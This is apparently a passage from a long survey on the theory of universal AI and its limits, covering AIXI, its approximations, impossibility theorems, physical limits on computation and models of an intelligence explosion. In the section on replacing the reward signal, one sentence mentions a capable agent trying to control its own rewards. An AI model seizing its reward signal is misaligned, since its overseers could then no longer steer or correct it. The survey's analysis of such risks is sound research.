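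The strong form of the standard requires the gap to shrink to zero and stay there. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that an agent that never acts at random cannot meet it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that such an agent cannot even guarantee a gap below a quarter of the maximum reward. The weak form requires only the average gap over time to shrink to zero. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails this too. Lattimore later designed an agent that meets the weak form on any reference machine by adding periods of deliberate exploration to Bayesian planning. Another remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

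More exploration is not always an improvement. Leike and Hutter point out that Lattimore's agent has to take actions it knows are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. An agent can even meet the weak standard by falling into a trap, because once all reward has ended, no policy could do better and the gap is zero. In a world where some mistakes are permanent, an agent either leaves some options untried or risks disaster to try them. Leike and Hutter left open what a good standard for general agents would be.

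As AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, though it may stay wrong about actions it never takes. Other guarantees cover restricted classes of environment. In one such class, each environment has a fixed set of states and the agent can always get back to any of them, so no mistake is permanent. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses all belong to this class learns to act optimally if its horizon keeps growing.

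In 2003 Hutter argued that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", and he expected it to depend only slightly on the reference machine. In 2015 he and Leike concluded that every optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on the choice of reference machine, and that AIXI was a relative theory of intelligence. An argument about risk that begins with what AIXI would do therefore has to specify a reference machine or show that the behaviour is the same on every reasonable one.

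### Why nobody can run AIXI

Evaluating the innermost sum in AIXI's equation requires determining which programs reproduce the agent's past. Some programs run for a very long time before they respond and others never respond, and Turing's halting theorem implies that no general method can tell them apart. A computer could improve its estimate by testing more programs for longer, but nobody could tell from the current estimate how far it was from the true value.

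Hutter therefore designed a limited version called AIXItl. It considers only policies whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per round, and it uses formal proofs to check how well they would do. He showed that, in a precise sense, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any other agent within the same limits. Its computing time is proportional to t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bytes, 2^l is about 10^241, so no computer could run this version either.

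Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score, even though no program can compute AIXI itself. If the agent discounts the future, rewards after some round hardly matter, so it could score nearly as well as AIXI by following a table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history up to that round. The table is finite, so a program that contains it exists, but nobody has a practical way to work out the entries or store them all.

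### An approximation that plays games

In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Joel Veness and colleagues replaced both parts of AIXI with methods a computer can run. A companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), presents the resulting agent as the first practical one built from the theory.

For planning, the agent samples possible futures instead of adding up all of them, and spends more of its samples on actions that look promising. For learning, it uses context tree weighting, a method that predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. It combines the predictions of a large family of models that differ in how many recent bits they use. Each update takes little time. The standard settings use the last 32 bits for a version of rock-paper-scissors, 42 for a small poker game and 96 for finding a goal on a 4-by-4 grid.

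The rock-paper-scissors game shows why planning matters. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. While the opponent is playing at random, an agent that looks only one round ahead has no reason to prefer any move. An agent that looks two rounds ahead plays scissors. A third of the time it loses to rock, then plays paper in the next round and is certain to win. Scissors wins as often as it loses against random play, so its average reward is zero, and the certain wins raise the long-run average to 0.25 per round.

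This agent had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and poker by 2011. Its success was good evidence that one general design could handle different tasks, but the tasks were small. The poker game, for instance, used a three-card deck. When Kim and Lee ran the agent again for their 2026 paper, they cut the sampled futures on the 4-by-4 grid to 40 per move to keep the running time manageable.

Building a working agent meant giving up universality. AIXI considers every computable environment, whereas this agent considers only patterns that show up in a fixed number of recent bits. If the right move depends on something that happened before those bits, and they contain no record of it, the agent cannot learn to make that move. Proofs that rely on the full universal prior do not apply to this agent.

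### Replacing the reward signal

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend the theory by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Their motive is partly safety, because a user could then state a goal directly instead of sending rewards that a capable agent might try to control.

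For some utility functions, no policy is best. Suppose that pressing a button for the first time in round t has utility 1 − 1/t. The agent should press it at some point, but waiting one more round is always better, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Roughly, continuity means that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines the history's utility to within any chosen margin.

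Some programs in the universal prior stop responding partway through. No method can filter out all such programs, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. They then value a policy by the worst outcome consistent with what the agent does know.

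How an ending is interpreted can change which action is better. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The reward in round t is multiplied by 2^(−t), so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If an ending means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. If an ending means ignorance, the agent assumes it gets the environment's lowest reward, 1, from then on. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so action 2 is better.

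When the lowest possible reward is 0, both interpretations give the usual value for AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory, and they accept that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Changing the utility function does not change the prior, so the problem of choosing a reference machine remains.

### An agent without a model of its environment

Unlike AIXI and all earlier agents with comparable proofs, Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, does not use an explicit model of the environment. Instead, it predicts for each action how much reward it will receive over the next H rounds if it takes that action now. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. Like AIXI, it predicts with a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses, but its hypotheses are about its own future reward rather than the environment.

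The agent cannot know the total reward for H rounds until they are over, so the most recent totals are always missing from its record. Kim and Lee solved this problem by using several predictors, each of which records a total only once every N rounds, where N is at least H. By the time a predictor makes its next forecast, all its earlier totals are complete.

They prove that the gap between this agent and the best policy eventually falls below any margin chosen in advance, which AIXI cannot guarantee. The agent achieves this by occasionally acting at random. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a margin of 0.1, the proof limits random exploration to one round in 2,000. But this agent also takes the risk that AIXI may avoid. In the lever example, its chance of touching B within 10,000 rounds is above 90%, whether or not B is a trap.

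The proof's one substantial assumption is that the agent's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its future reward. Those probabilities depend on how the agent will act, which depends on its predictions. Theorists can satisfy this assumption with an idealised device called a reflective oracle, but doing so is harder than satisfying AIXI's assumption that the environment is computable.

AIQI also has trouble learning from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee construct a game in which a player makes a fixed number of moves and wins the full prize only if every move is "1". A player who starts with "1" but later makes a different move wins nothing, while a player who starts with any other move wins a small prize. If AIQI learns from the records of a player who usually fails to keep playing "1", it concludes that it should not start with "1", because that player usually won nothing after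 doing so. An agent that learned the rules of the game would see that it could win the full prize by playing "1" every time.

Like most practical reinforcement learning, and unlike AIXI, AIQI works without an explicit model of the environment. AIQI is still an ideal agent that relies on perfect Bayesian prediction, but the proof shows that an agent can approach optimal behaviour without building an explicit world model. An argument about risk that depends on AIXI's world model therefore needs separate evidence that the system in question has an explicit world model.

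## What can no intelligent system compute, predict or learn?

Turing's halting theorem, which rules out running AIXI, is one of many limits on intelligent systems. Other theorems limit what a system can prove, predict, learn, or finish in a reasonable time. A survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), lists more than a dozen such results. Sceptics sometimes cite them against the idea of superintelligence, but how much they support that case depends on whether people face the same limits. If people do, a superintelligence would not be all-knowing, but these limits would not prevent machines from surpassing humans.

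### The halting problem

Suppose someone had a program called Halts that could take any program and any input, and always say correctly whether the program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input and works as follows:

1. It uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input.
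2. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is run on its own text, it runs for ever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run for ever. Halts is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Turing's theorem rules out a single method that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop. For many programs the answer is obvious, and running a program that stops will eventually show that it does. The hard cases are programs that are still running. On a machine with a fixed amount of memory, even these can be decided in principle, because the program must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But a memory of only 1,000 bits has 2^1,000 possible states, so waiting for a repeat is rarely practical. Similar arguments rule out a general test for many other properties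 of programs, including some that matter for safety.

People have shown no sign of escaping this limit. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. Anyone who could always tell whether a program stops could have settled the conjecture at once, but mathematicians have not settled it in more than 250 years.

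### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a program can check every proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

A slightly weaker version follows from the fact that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a formal system proves only true statements and can prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it never does. A computer could then go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that showed whether a given program stops. That would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists. The truths about halting that a system can't prove must concern programs that never stop, because a record of the run proves that a program stops. Adding one of these truths as an axiom makes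 it provable, but the enlarged system still can't prove some others.

The physicist Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem that human thought goes beyond what any ordinary computer can do. According to *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), Penrose allows that the mind may be computational in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, could match. He argues that mathematicians can see that a statement is true even though a given machine cannot prove it. But they can see this only if they know that the machine's system is consistent. Nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a human mind, and people often hold contradictory beliefs. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, Gödel's theorem applies to people too. Neither people nor neural networks have to prove a statement before acting on it, so both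 may be right about things they cannot prove.

### Sequences that defeat their predictors

Reversing each forecast of a computable predictor produces a computable sequence that it always gets wrong. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) builds on this fact, which theorists already knew. For example, suppose that a predictor chooses whichever symbol has appeared more often so far, and chooses 0 when there is a tie:

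| Symbols so far | Prediction | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is easy to continue. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same procedure would then produce a different sequence that this predictor also fails to predict. Random guessing doesn't help, because a program can estimate how likely the predictor is to choose each symbol and write down the less likely one, so that the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

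The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a short routine that reverses each forecast, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Legg uses this to show that a predictor must have a Kolmogorov complexity of at least about *n* bits to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, where learning means that the predictor eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. If the predictor were simpler than that, the sequence that defeats it would be one of those it is supposed to learn.

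Predictors close to this minimum exist. For *n* = 1,000, about 1,021 bits plus a constant are enough. The predictor stores the number of programs up to 1,000 bits long that print endless sequences. It runs every program up to that length in parallel until that many have produced enough output, then follows one that matches the data. No general method can calculate this number for every *n*, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

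A predictor can be much simpler than some of the sequences it learns. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever, a predictor that always predicts 0 makes no errors after the random bits. But a predictor that learns all sequences up to a high level of complexity must be complex.

Legg also proves that mathematicians cannot verify the most powerful predictors. His argument uses a program that searches the proofs of a formal system, one that proves only true statements, for a proof that some particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. The program needs only a fixed number of bits, plus about log₂ *n* to specify *n*. If it found a proof, it could print the predictor, so the program would be a short description of that predictor. But a predictor this powerful has no description much shorter than *n* bits. For large *n* this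 is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that this limit is reached when *n* is around 1,000. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The same applies to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict those rewards.

How much this matters in practice depends on computing time. Legg shows that one simple predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to generate, once *n* is large enough. Any sequence that requires a complex predictor is therefore so slow to compute that nobody will ever encounter it. But the simple predictor is also impossibly slow, since after 100 symbols it has to run about 2^101 programs for up to 2^101 steps each. A fast predictor still fails on some sequence that is quick to generate, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite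 of each forecast in almost no extra time.

If a computer could simulate a person's brain, it could produce a sequence that the person could predict no better than chance. So this limit applies to people too, and some predictors can still be much better than others. The need for complexity doesn't rule out powerful machines either, since a large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers, shaped by huge amounts of data, and is far more complex than a 1,000-bit program.

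### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems concern average performance over all possible problems, whereas Legg's result concerns the worst sequence for each predictor. David Wolpert published the version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a version for optimisation in 1997.

Suppose there are eight kinds of mushroom, and a learner knows that six of them are edible. There are four possibilities for the other two: both are edible, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. If these four cases are equally likely, guessing "both edible" gets two right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the last, for an average of one. Every other guess has the same average, so knowing about the first six doesn't help the learner classify the other two.

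In the optimisation version, a program tests options one at a time to find the one with the highest score. All methods that never repeat a test do equally well on average across every possible way to assign scores to a finite set of options, so moving towards better options is no more successful on average than moving towards worse ones.

Both theorems depend on giving every possibility equal weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says that this assumption "seems absurd when applied to any real world situations". Equal weighting treats each fact about the world as if a coin toss had settled it, so almost all the possibilities have no pattern to learn. If a world consists of *n* yes-or-no facts, fewer than one in a thousand such worlds has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the full list of facts.

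Tor Lattimore and Hutter reply in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that a learner should give simpler possibilities more weight, as the universal prior does. Under that weighting, some learners are better than others. In the mushroom example, suppose that "all eight are edible" has a probability of 0.7 because it is the simplest rule, and that the other three cases have 0.1 each. The guess "both edible" then gets 1.6 mushrooms right on average, while "both poisonous" gets 0.4. Micah Goldblum and colleagues extended the argument to neural networks in 2023. They argued that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity, even when they were designed for a different kind of data.

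*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's aim of judging decisions across many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, to weight those environments. It favours Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, which can, for example, compare methods by their worst results without assuming that simple worlds are more likely. No theorem can prove that our world is simple enough to learn about, but the long success of science is good evidence that much of it is.

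People also rely on the assumption that the world has patterns. Averaged over all possible worlds, a human expert would do no better than chance on unseen cases. The actual world does have patterns, and both people and machines can learn from them.

### How many examples are enough?

PAC learning theory has a formula for how many examples are enough. Let |H| be the number of rules under consideration, ε the highest acceptable error rate on new cases and δ the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse rule. A learner that picks any rule consistent with all *m* examples is safe if

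m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

To see why, take a rule whose error rate is above ε. The probability that it is right about all *m* random examples is below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them is right about all *m* examples is at most |H| × e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the bound.

Suppose the learner considers every rule that 100 bits can describe, or 2^100 rules. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (69.3 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 7,230 examples. Each extra bit adds only about 69 examples, so the bound for a million bits is around 69 million.

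The guarantee requires that one of the rules is correct, and that the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. If there are 1,000 possible cases and the learner considers all 2^1,000 ways to label them, the bound rises to about 69,600 examples, far more than the number of cases, so the guarantee is useless there. Learning from a small sample depends on ruling out most of the possibilities in advance.

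The formula does not account for the time it takes to find a rule that fits. A computer that checked a billion billion rules per second would need about 40,000 years to check all 2^100 rules. A learner can therefore have more than enough data and still fail because it lacks computing time.

### Problems that take too long

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, as it can with a completed sudoku. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. If they were the same, some algorithm would make it easy to solve enormous sudokus, plan global shipping, break the best encryption and automate mathematical proofs (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

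Most experts believe that P and NP are different. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a tractable time. For many of these problems, the time every known method takes grows roughly exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, a problem of size *n* = 100 takes about 40 trillion years with a method that needs 2ⁿ steps, and a thousandth of a second with one that needs *n*³ steps.

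Exponential growth in the number of steps needed to solve a problem gives sceptics a real argument. If a problem of size *n* takes *n*³ steps, a computer a million times faster could handle problems 100 times larger in the same time. If it takes 2^*n* steps, the faster computer could go only from size 100 to size 120. Where there is no shortcut, even a vastly more powerful system would not get much further than its predecessors, and physics limits how fast any computer can be.

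NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and many real instances are easier to solve. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, argues that complexity theory therefore gives no practical bound on what AI or people can do. Most theorems in the field describe exact methods that work on every instance, and how their running time grows as instances get arbitrarily large. The essay's claim goes a little too far, because modern encryption depends on problems that are believed to be hard in typical cases too. These problems use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and that a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

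Recent progress makes it more important to distinguish worst cases from useful ones. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people expected if P equalled NP, while encryption remains secure. Some assumptions behind hardness results are also being challenged. Genewein and colleagues cite two AI-generated "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the worst instances of a standard logic problem take exponential time to solve. Even a correct refutation would not show that P equals NP, because the hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

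People do not solve the worst instances of these problems either. A delivery driver planning a route for 50 stops settles for a good one without proving it is the shortest. A machine can use the same strategy and find a better route than the driver's.

### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. This is the most direct attempt to derive a limit on AI from computational hardness. They consider a system that resembles a human mind astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and they call today's AI systems "decoys" that are wrong in exponentially many situations.

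In a thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia has flawless examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, and need not succeed every time. The task is to find a program of limited size whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance. If 5 out of 1,000 possible responses would be human-like, chance is 0.5%, and the program has to beat that by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex.

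The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of limited size always predicts the single bit correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method:

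1. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviour.
2. Run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best.
3. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible under those assumptions, so Ingenia has no fast method. Van Rooij and colleagues also apply the result to single abilities such as language and perception. They add that engineers could not avoid the problem by building the abilities separately, because combining them would be intractable.

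Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the first step. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the examples in that step can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure (chess players, for instance, nearly always follow the rules), so a method could learn it well and still fail on those examples. The method would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

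To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks do it well. The proof would even apply to learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

One possible repair is to argue that, because people can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, human behaviour may include data that no method can learn. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning is impossible, but the task is of little interest because a human observer without the key could not predict the coded messages either.

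Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, because the proof never uses any fact about human behaviour. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce, which theorists already knew in broad terms. Guerzhoy does not claim that human-like intelligence is tractable to learn. Anyone trying to settle that question would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and would have to allow for learning methods whose built-in biases happen to suit that behaviour. Convolutional networks, for example, learn images easily because their design suits the structure of images.

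If the proof did apply to human behaviour, it would also be hard to explain how people came to exist. Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process can tractably produce human-level language, then either P equals NP or evolution was an exponentially unlikely accident. Evolution's success is evidence against a barrier in principle, but it is much weaker evidence that engineers can do the same with the time and resources they have, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years.

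## How far above human intelligence could machines go, and how fast?

Physics limits every computer, but those limits are far enough above the human brain's abilities to allow machines much more capable than people. How quickly machines could get there depends on whether AI research gets easier or harder as AI improves, and nobody can derive that from first principles.

### What physics allows

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 joules of heat for every bit it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A human brain uses about 20 watts, which at that minimum would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this limit, but ordinary chips erase bits all the time.

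Quantum mechanics also limits the speed of computation, because it restricts how fast a system with a given energy can change from one state to another. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter could process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd described an ideal one-kilogram computer that turns all its mass into energy and performs about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Nobody could build such a computer, which would contain as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb and run at hundreds of millions of degrees.

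The usual estimate for the brain comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2020 estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match human performance. He judged that, with the right software, 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

| | Steps per second | What counts as a step |
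|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's estimate for the brain | 10^15, possibly up to 10^21 | adding or multiplying two numbers |
| Landauer's limit for a 20-watt computer | 7 × 10^21 | erasing one bit |
| Bremermann's limit for one kilogram | 1.4 × 10^50 | processing one bit |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 5 × 10^50 | one change of quantum state |

These rows use different units, so dividing one by another gives only a rough comparison. A chip may erase thousands of bits to multiply two numbers. If it erased 10,000 bits, a machine running at Landauer's limit could match Carlsmith's central estimate on 0.03 watts, and 20 watts would run about 700 such machines. At his upper figure of 10^21 operations per second, one machine would need about 29,000 watts. Carlsmith estimated how much computation a digital computer would need to do the brain's work, which may differ from how much neurons do.

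The gap between the brain and Lloyd's computer remains large under any of these conversions. Even if each arithmetic operation took 10,000 of the computer's steps, it would still have more than 10^31 times the brain's estimated capacity. But computing power is not the same as intelligence, and even this much would not be enough to solve large instances of exponentially hard problems.

Machines also have advantages that do not depend on reaching these limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI can read several books in seconds and that its owners can copy it with everything it has learned. They think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together.

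### What faster thinking cannot speed up

Even a perfect reasoner has to work from imperfect measurements. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, then the forecast is good for about 20 days. Measuring today's weather a million times more precisely would add only about 40 days. A faster computer would not extend the forecast further if the current one could already finish it in time.

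Experiments also limit the speed of progress, because faster thinking doesn't make chemical reactions run, crops grow or patients recover any sooner. If a medical project needs one year of thinking and four years of trials, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the total from five years to just over four. Good simulations can replace some experiments, but researchers first need enough data to know that a simulation is accurate.

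Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from the known limits on superintelligence, including the logical ones, which concrete feats are possible. Their examples are curing ageing, simulating a full human brain, and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. None of these clearly breaks a law of physics, but any of them might need measurements or interventions that nobody can make. Anyone who argues that superintelligence could achieve a particular feat therefore needs evidence about that feat.

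Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible ceiling that comes from how developers train AI. Co-author Alexander Lerchner hypothesizes that systems trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. For example, they think it highly improbable that a modern model could arrive at general relativity if it were trained on just as much text but with no science from Newton onward. If the hypothesis is right, a single system might stay near human level, although many fast copies could still achieve more than people do. The new proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 do not refute the hypothesis, because a proof can be new without requiring a new concept.

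### Good's argument and a simple model

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), starts from a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

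The conclusion requires another premise. Suppose that each machine designs a better successor, but each improvement is half as large as the one before. If the first adds 1 to a starting level of 1, the levels are 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on, and they never reach 3, so there is no explosion.

A simple equation shows what the missing premise has to provide:

dI/dt = c × I^p

I is the level of intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent p is the returns to research, or how much faster progress becomes when the researchers are more intelligent. Doubling I makes progress 1.4 times as fast if p is 0.5, twice as fast if p is 1, and 2.8 times as fast if p is 1.5.

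If I starts at 1, the solution for p = 1 is I = e^(ct). For any other p it is I^(1−p) = 1 + (1 − p)ct. With c = 1 a year, this gives:

| | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| p = 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| p = 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinity |

Mathematicians call the growth in the last row hyperbolic. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a real process of this kind would eventually have to slow down, but a lot of growth could happen first.

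If p were close to 1, it would be hard to tell the cases apart from early data. After one year, I would be 2.6 for p = 0.9, 2.7 for p = 1 and 2.9 for p = 1.1. After ten years, it would be about 1,000 for p = 0.9, about 22,000 for p = 1 and infinite for p = 1.1. Forecasters can therefore agree on the data so far and still make very different predictions for the next decade.

No theorem fixes p. More intelligent researchers find ideas faster, but the ideas that remain may be harder to find, and p depends on which effect is stronger. The theory of AIXI describes an end point but not how hard it is to get closer to it. The equation also assumes that a system can safely hand over to its successor. Whether it can is a separate problem in the theory of embedded agents.

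### The case for acceleration

Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth through AI self-improvement, in 1985. Human researchers had been making computers cheaper at a steady rate. Once machines can do that research, each fall in price means the same money buys more machine researchers, so the next fall comes sooner. If the first halving of the price took four years and each later halving took half as long as the one before, the price would halve infinitely many times within eight years.

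Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the dispute is about how much more intelligence a system can gain by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. He looked for evidence in human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced both, yet people can build spacecraft. If returns to better brains diminished steeply, such a large gain in ability should have required far more brain tissue or far stronger selection. This is some evidence, but it comes from a single lineage, and much of the human advantage may come from language, which lets each generation build on the knowledge of earlier ones.

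In a 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of recent AI progress and might improve perhaps ten times faster once AI could fully automate the research. He also warned that diminishing returns and other bottlenecks might prevent this speedup.

### What would be growing?

Marcus Hutter asked this question in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). The quantity *I* in the equation cannot be the Legg-Hutter score for long, because that score never exceeds 1. Computing power, the number of AI researchers and their thinking speed are limited only by physics, but growth in any of them is not the same as growth in intelligence.

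Hutter imagined a society of digital minds inside a computer. If the computer's owners ran the whole simulation a thousand times faster, the minds would be no more intelligent than before. They would notice only that the outside world had slowed down, while people outside would see a society too fast to follow. The owners could instead use the extra computing power to run more minds, or to make each mind better at solving problems. Only making each mind better at solving problems would be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

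The distinction may matter less in practice than in the theory. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence.

The choice of scale also affects p. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so a forecaster measuring I would report p = 1, while one measuring its logarithm would report p = 0. A claim that AI progress is accelerating is clear only if it specifies the measure.

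### The case against

François Chollet denied that an intelligence explosion was possible in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on complexity theory, summarises the essay and replies to it in his blog post *Quickies*. According to Aaronson, Chollet cites the no-free-lunch theorem, then argues that most intelligence lies in culture and not in individuals, that very intelligent people do not achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and that people do not recursively improve themselves.

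Aaronson answers that the theorem concerns random problems and has no useful consequence for the limits of AI. He cites von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as examples of what very intelligent people have achieved. He grants that Chollet's essay contains valuable criticisms, but says it comes nowhere near a proof of impossibility. He finds Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as the near-certainty of enthusiasts such as Ray Kurzweil.

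Aaronson is right about the theorem. Chollet's point about culture is stronger, because it suggests that a brilliant machine would still depend on a slow, collective process. But machines can take part in that process too. Genewein and colleagues count the build-up of papers, software and data as one form of recursive improvement, and they expect AI systems to share what they learn much faster than people can. Machines could also rewrite their own design, which people cannot do.

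The philosopher David Thorstad made a more careful case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that sustained accelerating growth is a strong claim and that its supporters have not given enough evidence for it. In several fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. Thorstad also cited the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. In their best-known example, keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With a constant number of researchers, progress would have slowed, which corresponds to p below 1.

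Genewein and colleagues reply that AI changes how quickly a field can add researchers. They estimate that better chips, larger investments and more efficient algorithms multiply effective computing power by about 1.5, 2.5 and 3 a year respectively, or roughly tenfold together. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. They acknowledge that part of this growth comes from extra spending. Without it, the same increase would take nearly two years, still far less than the decades it took the chip industry. But the reply covers only the thinking part of research, and the additional researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

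### Estimating the strength of the feedback

Economists have since replaced the single exponent with quantities that AI companies could measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. A gain in efficiency affects later research directly, by making the next idea easier or harder to find, and indirectly, by making AI more capable and so more useful for research. If the two effects add up to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of people and chips.

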